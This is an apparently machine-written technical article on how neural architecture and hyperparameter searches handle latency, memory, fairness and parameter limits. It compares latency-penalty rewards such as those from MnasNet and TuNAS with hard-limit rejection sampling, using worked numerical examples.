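# Constraints and secondary objectives in neural architecture and hyperparameter search

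## How a search scores models, and what it means to honor a criterion

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. Training does not set the network's architecture (how many layers it has, of what kind, and how they connect) or its hyperparameters (such as how far each update moves the weights, how much random noise training injects, and how long it runs), so someone has to choose these beforehand. Engineers used to do this by hand, through trial and error. Neural architecture search and hyperparameter search automate the trials. A program proposes an architecture or a group of settings, trains a network with it, scores the network, and uses the score to choose what to try next.

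Predictive performance is the usual score, but it is not enough for many uses. In *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) list power consumption, memory and response time as limiting factors for models on phones, watches and embedded devices. They also point out that measuring performance involves choosing which errors matter more, since a diagnostic test that passes sick people as healthy usually does more harm than one that flags healthy people as sick. An engineer can add such a requirement to the score as a criterion. Whether the search meets it or gives it up for a few tenths of a point of accuracy depends a good deal on how the engineer includes it.

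### Inner training and the outer loop

An architecture or hyperparameter search runs inner training inside an outer loop. Inner training adjusts the weights of a single network, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error on the training examples, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. The outer loop proposes architectures or hyperparameters, scores the trained networks, and keeps the better ones. Fitness is the score or ranking it uses to decide which to keep. The literature calls this the reward when the outer loop uses reinforcement learning.

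White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write the basic problem in one line:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here *a* is an architecture from the allowed set, *w* stands for the weights, and *L* is a loss, which rises with the network's errors. The right-hand part is inner training, which finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training data for a given architecture. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which picks the architecture whose trained network has the lowest loss on validation data, a separate set of examples not used in gradient descent. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) also describes architecture search as an upper-level problem with a lower-level problem nested inside it. If *a* is a list of hyperparameters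 instead, the same formula describes hyperparameter search.

The outer loop needs only a number for each trained network, not the gradient of that number with respect to the weights. Fitness can therefore include measured running time or the gap in error rates between two groups of people, whether or not gradient descent could use them. However, fitness affects the weights only indirectly, by determining which networks survive.

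Careful studies also hold back test data that neither process uses, because a program that compares hundreds of networks on the same validation examples tends to favor some that scored well on them by chance. Karl and colleagues warn that any use of test data during the search makes the final estimate too optimistic.

### Architectures, settings, and populations

The two kinds of search overlap, and some researchers treat architecture search as a branch of hyperparameter search. White and colleagues distinguish the two by what the program searches over. Hyperparameters are mostly independent settings, while an architecture is a graph of connected operations, and common sets of candidate architectures range from a few thousand to more than 10<sup>20</sup>. Nobody can train that many networks, so most methods estimate a candidate's fitness by sharing weights among similar candidates, training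 briefly, or predicting the final score from an early one. Some more recent searches also use language models, most often to rewrite or recombine the code of candidate architectures inside an evolutionary search, according to *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026).

For hyperparameters, the older approach is to look for one good configuration and reuse it. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) contrasts this with methods that adjust the settings while a model trains. Population-based training is a method of the latter kind, and some of the later work on fairness and robustness builds on it. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it with a single objective. It works like this:

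1. Start a population of networks in parallel, each with its own random weights and hyperparameters.
2. Train each one by gradient descent for a while, then measure its fitness.
3. If a network ranks in the bottom 20%, overwrite it with a copy, weights and hyperparameters both, of one drawn at random from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and go on training.

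The copying and perturbing repeat until training ends. (The 20% and the two factors come from one of several variants in the paper.) No network restarts from scratch, so the whole search can take about as long as one training run, and the surviving network has typically trained under settings that changed along the way.

Jaderberg and colleagues used population based training with 40 networks on a set of 3D navigation and memory games, and raised average performance to 106% of the human level, from 93% under random search. They also showed that the method's main weakness is that it is greedy. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results, because a network that leads early can take over before a slower starter has time to improve. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found that this greediness can leave the final networks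 worse than a good hand-tuned schedule would.

More recently, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models that learn by reinforcement from automatically checkable answers. On logic puzzles, it compared a population of eight learners with eight independent runs on the same computing budget. From a carefully tuned start, average test accuracy late in training was 77.6% for the population and 75.4% for the independent runs. From a deliberately poor start, it was 76.4% and 40.9%. With the tuned start, someone keeping only the best model would have gained almost nothing from using a population, because the learner that scored highest on validation data reached 78.1% test accuracy in the population and 78.0% among the independent runs.

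Xu and colleagues also faced noisy fitness scores. Their validation set for the puzzles has 229 problems, so with one attempt per problem, a score near 76% would have a standard error of almost three percentage points. They therefore replace a learner only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best learner by more than a set margin.

### Objectives and hard limits

An added criterion can enter the fitness as an objective, which rewards every improvement, or as a hard limit, a threshold that a model must meet to be eligible. A model that meets every hard limit is feasible. Karl and colleagues illustrate the choice with memory, asking whether a model should use as little as possible or only has to fit. On a chip with 512 kilobytes of memory, a 600-kilobyte model is useless, and a 300-kilobyte model may be no more useful than a 400-kilobyte one. A hard limit suits this case because an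 objective would keep rewarding memory savings that nobody needs, and the search might sacrifice accuracy to achieve them.

Current software offers both. *elasticAI.explorer*, the framework of Maman, Hettstedt and colleagues (2026), checks hard limits first and can abandon a candidate that fails without evaluating it further. By default it then adds the objectives and any soft constraints into one weighted sum, using weights the user has to supply. Combining several objectives into a single number this way is called scalarization. The weights set an exchange rate between criteria, which is how much one must improve to offset a one-unit loss in another. A penalty uses such a rate to lower fitness as the added criterion worsens, but it forbids nothing.

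Searches over language-model designs use the same techniques. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports a search for small language models that predict text as well as possible within a target response time, measured as the time to generate about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) on one graphics processor. *LLMForge* (2026) combines several objectives with a set of limits and keeps an archive of the feasible models that no other feasible model beats on one objective while at least matching on the rest.

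### Selection alone, or a weight in the loss

A criterion can affect the finished network in two ways, and papers do not always make clear which one is responsible.

A search can honor a criterion through selection alone. Inner training ignores the criterion, and the outer loop then measures it and keeps the networks that do well. Searches usually handle response time this way, because the architecture largely determines how fast a network runs on a given device. Fitting the weights changes little about the speed, so the search can improve it only by choosing among architectures. Selection achieves little if the candidates barely differ on the criterion, as when all of them are trained only for accuracy and turn out about equally unfair.

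The other route puts the criterion into the training loss, with a weight in front of it, and lets the search set that weight. Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, do this for fairness. Their training loss is

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between groups}$$

where the gap is the difference in average prediction between, say, men and women. The search picks λ from ten values between 0 and 10. Gradient descent now pushes the weights themselves toward a smaller gap, and pushes harder the larger λ is. They treat robustness to attack in the same way, with a coefficient on a term for deliberately disturbed inputs.

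The λ term does not guarantee fairness, because λ is another hyperparameter that the outer loop adjusts to raise fitness. The search can set λ to zero, which leaves only the ordinary loss. If fitness measures only accuracy, and a high λ lowers accuracy, the search will eliminate networks with a high λ.

A toy problem from Jaderberg and colleagues shows both routes. The true goal is to maximize 1.2 − (x² + y²), but gradient descent can only maximize a stand-in, 1.2 − (h₁x² + h₂y²), whose weights h₁ and h₂ are hyperparameters. Both x and y start at 0.9. A run with weights (1, 0) brings x to zero but never moves y, so it stalls at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. A run with weights (0, 1) moves only y and stalls at the same value. When the weaker run periodically copies the better one and then perturbs h₁ and h₂, the pair reaches the true maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement came from the copying, and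 perturbation added a little. Fitness in this example was the true goal itself, which is not the case for most measurements in practice.

### Four models

Suppose that a search for a phone app has produced four networks (the figures are invented):

| Model | Response time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 ms | 74.0% |
| B | 80 ms | 75.0% |
| C | 100 ms | 76.6% |
| D | 90 ms | 74.5% |

A search on accuracy alone picks C. With a hard limit of 80 ms, only A and B are feasible, and the search picks B.

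Even without a limit or a rule for trading milliseconds against points of accuracy, we can rule out model D. One model dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. B is both faster and more accurate than D, so B dominates D, and there is no reason to choose D if only speed and accuracy matter. None of A, B and C dominates another, since each gain in accuracy comes with a longer running time. The Pareto front is the set of objective values of the models that no other model dominates. In this table, it consists of (70 ms, 74.0%), (80 ms, 75.0%) and (100 ms, 76.6%). A search can return the whole front and leave the choice to a person, or use dominance to rank a population of models during training.

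### Three tests of honoring a criterion

"The search respected the limit" can mean several things, and a model may meet the limit in one sense but not another. Three tests distinguish these senses.

- **The search's own measurement.** Does the chosen model meet the criterion on the numbers that the search used? For B this means that the search recorded 80 ms or less.
- **A fresh measurement.** Does the model still meet it when someone measures again, on test data that played no part in the choice, or on the actual phone if the search relied on a formula?
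- **The property people wanted.** Does meeting the criterion bring what it was there for, in this case an app that does not keep its users waiting?

For a hard limit, the first two tests have a yes-or-no answer. An objective has no threshold, so these tests compare the result with the trade-off set by the fitness function. If someone sets a low penalty on delay and the search returns C, the search has followed that trade-off. Any objection would be to that person's choice of penalty, which falls under the third test.

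A model can fail on a fresh measurement without any trick being involved. When Jaderberg and colleagues selected translation models by BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, the gain over a highly tuned baseline was 0.52 points on the validation set and 0.35 on the test set. Luck in selection may not explain the whole difference, since the sets contain different sentences, but one should expect some shrinkage of this kind. The same shrinkage can make a model that barely met a limit fail it when measured again.

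The third test can fail while the other two pass. Dushatskiy and colleagues trained networks to label photographs of celebrities as attractive or not, and noticed that many networks in the population gave every photograph the same label. Such a network is useless, but it treats men and women identically, so its fairness score is perfect and will stay perfect on new photographs. This kind of failure often comes from using a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than the one that matters. *Nemotron-Flash* credits part of its gain to combinations of layers that fit more parameters into the same response time, and a search that limited parameters as a proxy for response time would have penalized those combinations.

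The best model under a limit is often at or just below it, as B is at exactly 80 ms, and this is usually no cause for suspicion. Along the Pareto front, slower models are more accurate, so a search that maximizes accuracy tends to pick a model near the limit, and the more candidates it has, the nearer that model tends to be. There are exceptions. With a limit of 95 ms, the search still picks B, 15 ms under the limit, because C is too slow and D is worse. A limit of "at most 80 ms" permits 80 ms, but a model at the limit has no room for error, so it fails if it runs 2 ms slower on the real phone. An engineer who wants a margin has to specify it, for instance by setting the limit at 75 ms. The search then returns A, which is one point less accurate than B.

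## Penalties that set a price on latency

When engineers add a latency penalty, they decide how much accuracy a given amount of time is worth. The search then trades one for the other at that rate, even when the result is not what the engineers intended. Several later searches copied or amended the penalty from *MnasNet* (2018), in which Google researchers searched for image classifiers that run on phones. The phones and networks in that work are out of date, but the formula's behavior does not depend on them, and researchers were still publishing rewards of this general kind in October 2026.

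### An exponent as an exchange rate

The search uses reinforcement learning, with this reward:

$$R = \text{ACC} \times \left(\frac{\text{LAT}}{T}\right)^{w}$$

ACC is the network's accuracy, LAT is its latency (the time it takes to process one image), T is a target latency, and w is a negative number. The reward equals the accuracy if the network runs in exactly T, and is lower if the network is slower and higher if it is faster.

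The researchers had noticed that doubling a network's latency usually raised its accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, for example from 70% to 73.5%. They wanted networks at different points along the Pareto front to earn similar rewards, so they chose the w at which such a doubling breaks even. Take one network with accuracy *a* and latency *l*, and another with accuracy 1.05*a* and latency 2*l*. Their rewards are equal when

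$$1.05\,a \left(\frac{2l}{T}\right)^{w} = a \left(\frac{l}{T}\right)^{w}, \quad \text{so} \quad 2^{w} = \frac{1}{1.05} \quad \text{and} \quad w = -\frac{\ln 1.05}{\ln 2} \approx -0.07.$$

This penalty depends on the percentage change in latency, not the change in milliseconds. For a network with 75% accuracy, offsetting a 10% increase in latency takes a gain of half a percentage point in accuracy, and offsetting a doubling takes 3.7 points. At w = −0.15, the required gains are 1.1 and 8.2 points.

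The target latency T does not affect which network gets the highest reward when the same exponent w applies to every network. The factor (LAT/T)<sup>w</sup> equals LAT<sup>w</sup> times T<sup>−w</sup>, and T<sup>−w</sup> is the same for every network. With w = −0.07, moving the target from 75 ms to 150 ms therefore raises all the rewards by about 5% without changing their order. The general formula in *MnasNet* allows one exponent for networks within the target and another for slower ones, and T matters when these differ. The main experiments used −0.07 for both.

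Applied to the four invented phone models from the previous section, with T = 80 ms, the formula gives these rewards:

| Model | Latency | Accuracy | Reward at w = −0.07 | Reward at w = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 ms | 74.0% | 74.7 | **75.5** |
| B | 80 ms | 75.0% | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| C | 100 ms | 76.6% | **75.4** | 74.1 |
| D | 90 ms | 74.5% | 73.9 | 73.2 |

C scores highest at w = −0.07 and A at w = −0.15. B, which a hard limit of 80 ms would select, scores highest only if w lies between roughly −0.095 and −0.100. An engineer who wants the best model at 80 ms could calculate that range only with the accuracies of the competing models, which the search is supposed to find. In practice the engineer has to guess an exponent, run the search, and check the latency of the resulting model.

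### Results for a target of 75 milliseconds

*MnasNet* searched a space of about 10<sup>13</sup> architectures. A small neural network, called the controller, proposed architectures in batches. The system trained each proposal for five epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and checked its accuracy on 50,000 images held out from training. It also timed each proposal on Pixel 1 phones, because operation counts can be a poor guide to speed. It then used the reward to update the controller, making high-scoring choices more likely in the next batch. One search sampled about 8,000 networks and took four and a half days on 64 of Google's TPU processors.

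Five epochs of training are too few to show a network's final accuracy, so the researchers fully trained 15 of the search's top performers, then picked three with different trade-offs. The table compares these three with MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network whose latency was the basis for the 75 ms target. The rewards in the table come from the final accuracies, which differ from the rough ones used during the search.

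| Network | Latency | Accuracy | Reward at T = 75 ms, w = −0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 75 ms | 72.0% | 72.00 |
| MnasNet-A1 | 78 ms | 75.2% | 74.99 |
| MnasNet-A2 | 84 ms | 75.6% | 75.00 |
| MnasNet-A3 | 103 ms | 76.7% | 75.02 |

All three searched networks exceed the 75 ms target, A3 by 37%, so a hard limit at 75 ms would have excluded them all. Their rewards are within 0.03 points of each other, which leaves almost no basis for choosing the 78 ms network over the 103 ms one.

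The researchers intended this. They considered maximizing accuracy under a hard latency limit but decided against it, because each search took a lot of compute and they wanted several trade-offs from a single one. An exponent that gives networks along the whole front about the same score serves that purpose well. It also makes "target" a misleading word for T, and someone who took the top-scoring network without checking its latency could have ended up with the 103 ms one.

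The penalty did have an effect, though. An earlier search, NASNet, had optimized accuracy alone and returned a network with 74.0% accuracy at 183 ms. When the researchers searched the same set of candidate architectures with the latency reward, they got 72.0% at 100 ms. With their setting of w = −0.07, giving up two points of accuracy to save 83 ms raises the reward by about 1.5%. The later improvement to 75.2% at 78 ms came from also changing the set of candidates.

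With both exponents at −0.07, the controller sampled most heavily around 75 ms, but it also tried networks below 40 ms and above 110 ms. T alone cannot explain the concentration around 75 ms, which probably arose because the available layer counts and widths were variations on those of MobileNetV2, which takes 75 ms. The researchers also ran a search aimed at 22 ms and got networks at 22.0 and 23.2 ms. They could evidently steer the search toward much faster networks, although with equal exponents, changing T alone would not have been enough.

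### A steeper exponent for small networks

The 5% rule was observed in networks of a certain size and does not hold for much smaller ones. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) used the same controller and the same kind of search space to design a large network with a target of around 80 ms and a small one for cheaper devices. For the large network, the search gave results similar to the earlier ones, so the researchers started from MnasNet-A1. For the small network, they changed w from −0.07 to −0.15 because accuracy rises much more steeply with latency among small networks.

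Their finished networks show the difference. Widening MobileNetV3-Small from three quarters of its standard width to the full width takes latency from 12.8 to 15.8 ms and accuracy from 65.4% to 67.4%. If accuracy kept rising at that rate, doubling the latency would add about 10% in relative terms. The same change to MobileNetV3-Large takes it from 39 to 51 ms and from 73.3% to 75.2%, which works out at about 7% per doubling. (These are widened copies of a single design, so they only approximate the choices that a search faces.)

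At w = −0.07, a doubling of latency needs to improve accuracy by only 5% to keep the reward the same. In a search among small networks, extra latency would therefore nearly always raise the reward, and the search would drift toward larger networks than intended. At −0.15, the required improvement is 11%, which is close to what a doubling actually brings at that size.

The researchers used a second procedure, NetAdapt, to reach the final latency rather than relying on the exponent. NetAdapt trims the layers of the network found by the search, one step at a time. Each step generates a set of trimmed versions that each cut latency by at least 1% of the starting network's latency, trains them briefly, and keeps the one that loses the least accuracy per millisecond saved. Trimming stops when the network reaches the target latency, whereas the reward with equal exponents has no stopping rule tied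 to the target. The researchers then trained the final design from scratch.

*Searching for MobileNetV3* also reports a new latency measurement for MnasNet-A1 on a Pixel 1, 71 ms instead of 78 ms. This 7 ms difference is larger than the 3 ms by which the network had missed its target.

### Why a fixed exponent lands on different latencies

A developer whose network must run in a fixed time, for example to keep up with a camera, wants the best accuracy at one particular latency. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, examined how well existing rewards served that purpose. Their system, TuNAS, trains one large network that contains all the candidates and uses the shared weights to estimate each candidate's accuracy. Its controller keeps a probability for every option at each decision, such as how wide a given layer should be, and adjusts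 these probabilities by reinforcement learning. At the end of the search, TuNAS selects the most probable option for each decision.

They explained the problem using a graph with latency on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, where each contour connects points that earn the same reward. Contours for higher rewards lie closer to the top left, where networks are fast and accurate. The search ends up where the highest reachable contour touches the Pareto front of the available networks.

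With a single exponent, the accuracy–latency frontier and the curve of equal reward are both smooth and have similar slopes. The exponent of −0.07 was chosen to make the slopes similar. Because the curves are nearly parallel, a different training recipe or set of candidates that tilts the frontier slightly can move the point where they touch a long way along it.

In the four-model example, changing one model's accuracy by a tenth of a point can change which model the search returns. At w = −0.097, B wins with a reward of 75.00, against 74.96 for both A and C. Raising A's accuracy from 74.0% to 74.1% would make the search return A, a 70 ms model, while raising C's from 76.6% to 76.7% would instead make it return C, a 100 ms model. When Bender and colleagues trained one architecture five times in the same way, its validation accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 76.5%, so a tenth of a point is well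 within ordinary variation.

Real searches were less erratic, but five identical searches with an exponent of −0.07 still returned networks with latencies from 74 to 82 ms and test accuracies from 74.2% to 75.1%. The slower networks were generally more accurate, so much of the variation in accuracy came from poor control over latency. To get near a chosen latency reliably, Bender and colleagues had to run the search with seven exponents, from −0.03 to −0.09, and retune whenever they changed the candidates or details of the search. They also considered taking a network near the target latency and widening or narrowing all its layers to fit. That reduced the variation in accuracy but still required a well-chosen exponent and added another step.

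### A steep penalty above the target

An obvious fix is to penalize only networks that exceed the target, and to penalize them heavily. *MnasNet* includes this version, with an exponent of 0 for networks within the target and −1 for slower ones, and describes it as a hard constraint. It is still a penalty, because a network 10% over the target loses about 9% of its reward but can still be selected.

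This penalty works well for scoring finished models. With a target of 80 ms, A and B keep their scores of 74.0 and 75.0, while C falls to 61.3 and D to 66.2. B scores highest with any exponent more negative than about −0.095, so the exponent no longer has to fall within a narrow range.

Bender and colleagues found that when they made this penalty too steep, the controller sampled networks near 75 ms although the target was closer to 85 ms. This happens because the controller learns a set of probabilities for sampling networks, and training adjusts them to raise the average reward of the sampled networks. If the samples center on the target latency, many exceed it and incur the penalty, which lowers the average.

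Suppose, for illustration, that half the controller's samples come out 5 ms above its average latency and half 5 ms below, and that accuracy is around 75%. If the average is at an 85 ms target and the exponent is −1, half the samples take 90 ms and are penalized 4.2 points each, for an average penalty of 2.1 points across all samples. If the average moves down to 80 ms, the slowest samples take 85 ms, so none are penalized. By the 5% rule, this move lowers accuracy by only about 0.3 points, so keeping the average below the target increases the controller's reward.

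*MnasNet* reports the same tendency, with the controller concentrating on faster networks under the steep penalty. The search then leaves some of the permitted time unused and gives up some accuracy that the developer could have had within the latency limit.

### A penalty on both sides of the target

Bender and colleagues proposed charging for distance from the target in either direction:

$$R = Q + \beta \left| \frac{\text{LAT}}{T} - 1 \right|$$

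Q is the estimated accuracy as a fraction, and β is a negative weight. The reasoning is that larger networks are usually more accurate, so the best network within a time limit should be close to that limit, and the search can focus there. This reward's contours have a sharp corner at T, so a frontier that shifts a little still touches the highest contour at the corner.

For the four models with T = 80 ms, B scores highest at any β more negative than −0.064. C is 25% over the target, so its penalty is a quarter of β's size, and B beats it once that penalty exceeds C's 0.016 lead in accuracy. A is less accurate than B and is also penalized, so it can't win at any β. B's winning range has no upper limit on the size of β, whereas with the single exponent the range was 0.006 wide.

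β still has to be strong enough. Bender and colleagues tried a series of weights and recorded the average latency of the networks that the controller sampled near the end of each search. It was 134 ms at β = −0.01 and 104 ms at −0.02. From −0.05 to −1.00 it stayed between 83 and 84 ms. The 5% rule predicts a turning point of about this size. For a network with 76% accuracy, 1% more latency should bring about 0.05 points, and β = −0.05 charges 0.05 points for it. Below that strength the search goes on buying accuracy with time, and above it the exact weight matters little.

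The final network could miss the latency target even when the sampled networks met it on average. At β = −0.05, the sampled networks averaged 84.2 ms, but the one assembled from the most probable options took 75.8 ms. Bender and colleagues dealt with this by raising the controller's learning rate over the course of the search. The controller explores slowly at first, and by the end it gives nearly all the probability to one option for each choice, so a typical sample and the final network are almost the same.

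They then compared the two rewards for a target of 84 ms, running the whole search five times with each:

| Reward | Latency | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single exponent | 79.5 ± 3.3 ms | 74.8 ± 0.3% |
| Absolute value | 84.1 ± 0.4 ms | 75.0 ± 0.1% |

The new reward did not find a better trade-off between speed and accuracy. Its networks were slightly slower and slightly more accurate, as one would expect from the frontier. What it improved was control over where on the frontier the search stopped, and this made the sweep over seven exponents unnecessary. One search now did the work of seven. (The latencies are sums of stored timings for each operation, which the researchers used because two phones could disagree by several milliseconds about the same network.)

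The absolute-value reward treats 84 ms as a target, not a ceiling, so a result of 84.1 ms counts as a success. A developer whose application fails above 84 ms has to set a lower target.

The reward also penalizes models for being faster than the target. Suppose the phone search found a fifth model with 70 ms latency and 75.2% accuracy. This model dominates B. But at β = −0.07, it loses 0.9 points for being 12.5% under the target and scores 74.3, while B scores 75.0, so the search would keep B. Such cases should be rare if larger networks really are more accurate, but the reward depends on that assumption and includes no test of it.

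*Discovering Multi-Hardware Mobile Models via Architecture Search* (2020) extends the absolute-value reward to networks that have to run on several kinds of chip. It divides the latency on each chip by that of a reference network, MobileNetV1, and takes the average or maximum of the results. With the average, low latency on one chip can offset high latency on another, so the choice matters if every device has its own deadline.

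### Exchange rates in a 2026 search

Penalties remain in use, although Yang, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *TabNAS*, found that they can steer a search away from the best network within a limit. A recent example comes from Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage You Can Steer*, who searched for small image classifiers for microcontrollers, mainly to test a statistical filter that decides which candidates are worth training. They adapted their reward from *MARCO* (2025), an earlier search for small devices:

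$$R = A - 0.2\,\frac{\text{latency}}{\text{latency budget}} - 1.0 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{memory} - \text{memory budget}}{\text{memory budget}}\right)$$

A is accuracy as a fraction. The budgets in the standard setting are 0.3 ms and 512 kilobytes, and the latency and memory values come from a formula rather than measurements on a physical chip. *MARCO* had used a fixed penalty for exceeding the memory budget. Brandimarte and colleagues made the penalty grow with the excess, so that the reward would indicate whether the controller was getting closer to the budget.

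Because the reward is a sum, its exchange rates are easy to read off:

| Change | Accuracy needed to offset it |
|---|---|
| 0.03 ms more latency (10% of the budget), anywhere | 2 points |
| 51 kB more memory (10% of the budget), within the budget | none |
| 51 kB more memory, beyond the budget | 10 points |

The latency budget only sets the unit for measuring latency. The penalty grows at the same rate on both sides of 0.3 ms, so going from 0.2 to 0.23 ms lowers the reward as much as going from 0.3 to 0.33 ms. A device that needs an answer within 0.3 ms gains nothing from a network that takes half that time, but this reward gives the faster network a 10-point advantage. The penalty is also steep by earlier standards. At the budget, 1% more latency lowers the reward as much as losing 0.2 points of accuracy, roughly four times the penalty that w = −0.07 gives a network with 75% accuracy.

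The memory term acts more like a limit. A 600-kilobyte network would need 17 more points of accuracy than an equally fast one that fits, and a search will seldom find that much. But the term does not always rule out small overruns. A 515-kilobyte network loses only 0.6 points, so it beats an equally fast 512-kilobyte network that is one point less accurate, even though only the smaller one fits on a 512-kilobyte chip. The penalty also depends on the budget. When Brandimarte and colleagues cut the memory budget to 256 kilobytes in a harder test, the penalty per kilobyte doubled, so one point of accuracy offset only 2.6 kilobytes of excess instead of 5.1.

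Most architectures in that test were over the memory budget. The controller was guided only by the penalty and kept exploring networks that did not fit. For the final comparison, Brandimarte and colleagues counted only the best network that did fit. Its reward after 1,000 evaluations was 0.659, averaged over three runs, compared with 0.656 for random sampling restricted to feasible networks. The gap is well within the variation between runs, so there is no sign that training helped the controller find a better feasible network.

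This may be partly because reinforcement learning raises the average reward, while the user keeps only the best network. The same mismatch made the TuNAS controller overcautious. In a separate comparison with the 512-kilobyte budget, the average score of the controller's proposals rose from 0.25 to 0.40 during the search, but its best network scored only 0.704, while random sampling found one that scored 0.725.

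Brandimarte and colleagues also tried to make the controller explore more by replacing its reward with the improvement over the best network so far, or zero if there was none, plus a bonus for networks whose reward was hard to predict. In two of eight runs, the bonus drove the controller into the region over the memory budget, and its rewards on the original formula became strongly negative. The original reward still included the memory penalty at its full weight of 1.0, but the floor at zero kept most of the penalty from reaching the controller. Before the bonus, a network far over the budget scored the same as a mediocre one that fit, so any bonus for unpredictability could make the controller favor the oversized network.

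## Hard limits that rule models out

An engineer can easily apply a hard limit to a list of finished models by deleting those over the limit and taking the best of the rest. Applying the limit during a search is harder, because most searches choose new candidates based on those already tried. The way a search handles candidates over the limit can therefore affect which candidates it finds within the limit.

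### A limit of 25 parameters

Yang and colleagues built an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs and gives one output, with two hidden layers in between. Each hidden layer can have 2, 3 or 4 units, and the whole network may have at most 25 parameters. Every unit has one weight for each value it receives, plus a constant called a bias. With *a* units in the first hidden layer and *b* in the second, the total is

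$$3a + (a+1)\,b + (b+1)$$

which gives these nine sizes:

| | 2 units in second layer | 3 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 units in first layer** | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| **3 units in first layer** | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| **4 units in first layer** | 25 | 31 | 37 |

The limit rules out 3-4, 4-3 and 4-4 (the first number is the size of the first layer). Of the six remaining networks, 4-2 has the lowest loss, so a search should return it.

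The controller in this example keeps a separate set of probabilities for each layer, as the one in TuNAS did. In a larger problem with three layers and 20 possible sizes for each, it would learn 60 values instead of one for each of the 8,000 possible networks. But whether a network fits depends on all its layers together. At the start, when every size is equally likely, two thirds of the networks with 4 units in the first layer are too big. The controller therefore gets mostly poor rewards for that choice and drops it before learning to choose 2 units for the second layer.

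The absolute-value reward makes this worse, since it charges for distance from the target on either side. Averaging over the sizes of the other layer gives the typical distance from 25 parameters for each choice:

| Units | As first layer | As second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 20% |
| 3 | 13% | 16% |
| 4 | 24% | 25% |

The penalty pulls both layers toward 3 units, and 3-3 has exactly 25 parameters, so it incurs no penalty. Enlarging only the first layer to 4 units gives 31 parameters, and shrinking only the second to 2 gives 20, both of which are penalized. Moving from 3-3 to 4-2 means changing both layers at once, which is unlikely when the controller adjusts each layer independently.

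The reward formula ranks the feasible networks correctly. The 4-2 network also has exactly 25 parameters, so it incurs no penalty, and its loss is the lowest of the six. But the controller did not find it. When Yang and colleagues set the penalty weight to −2, the search settled on a feasible network that was worse than 4-2. At −1, the penalty was too weak, and the search returned a network over the limit.

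### Learning only from the networks that fit

Their remedy takes the limit out of the reward altogether:

1. Sample a network from the current probabilities and count its parameters.
2. If it is over the limit, discard it and leave the probabilities as they are.
3. If it fits, estimate its quality and compare that with a running average of recent scores.
4. Make the network more likely if it beat the average and less likely if it did not, using its probability *among the feasible networks*.

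In symbols, the controller follows the gradient of

$$(Q(y) - \bar{Q}) \, \log \frac{P(y)}{P(\text{feasible})}$$

where *Q(y)* is the quality of the sampled network *y*, *Q̄* is the running average, *P(y)* is the probability of sampling *y*, and *P*(feasible) is the probability that a random sample fits. Dividing the one by the other gives the conditional probability in step 4.

The division matters because discarding networks distorts the sample. In the toy example, a third of all networks have 4 units in the first layer, but only one in six of the feasible ones do. An update that ignored the discarding would be calculated as if the share were still a third. It would therefore lower the probability of choosing 4 units when the feasible networks scored above the running average, and raise it when they scored below. Yang and colleagues saw failures of both kinds when they removed this term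 in a larger search. In one version, the feasible samples scored below the average at first, the largest layers came to dominate, and the share of feasible samples fell to zero. In another, the controller kept choosing the feasible networks it happened to sample early and hardly explored further.

For a small set of candidates, a program can calculate *P*(feasible) exactly. For a large set, it samples a few thousand networks from the current probabilities and uses the fraction that fit as an estimate. This takes little compute because counting parameters requires no training.

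When the search ends without settling on a single network, the program draws 500 samples from the final probabilities and returns the largest that fit the parameter limit. Parameter counts are exact, so whatever it returns always meets the limit. In the toy example, it returned 4-2.

### Results on real data

Yang and colleagues then compared the two approaches on Criteo, a large dataset of online ad clicks. The networks had three hidden layers, each with 20 possible sizes. The limit was 41,153 parameters, the number in the 32-144-24 network, which they already knew was among the best for its size.

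The search with the absolute-value penalty returned 32-64-96, which has 41,345 parameters and a loss of 0.4461. This network is slightly over the size limit and has a higher loss than 32-144-24 (0.4454), which the rejection method found. Of all the settings that got within 5% of the target size, more than 90% led to 32-64-96 or to one other network that was also worse than 32-144-24.

The two networks differ by 0.0007 in loss. This gain is probably real, since retraining the same network usually changes the loss by less (the standard deviation is 0.0002 to 0.0003). But it is small, below the roughly 0.001 that Yang and colleagues cite as a rule of thumb for a significant improvement on Criteo.

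Like most of the best networks in these experiments, 32-144-24 has a bottleneck, a narrow layer next to a wide one. The penalty works against this shape for the same reason that it worked against 4-2. Wide layers tend to push a network over the limit and narrow ones tend to make it predict poorly, so a controller that evaluates each layer on its own tends to settle on medium sizes.

The evidence from Volkert, a dataset with ten classes, is weaker. With four hidden layers and a limit of 27,882 parameters, the penalty found networks with error rates of 33.0% to 33.1%. The rejection method found the reference network, at 32.4%, and others between 32.0% and 32.8%. All of these had lower error rates than the penalty's networks, but the reference network's advantage is about 0.6 points, and Yang and colleagues treat differences under 0.8 points on this dataset as possible noise.

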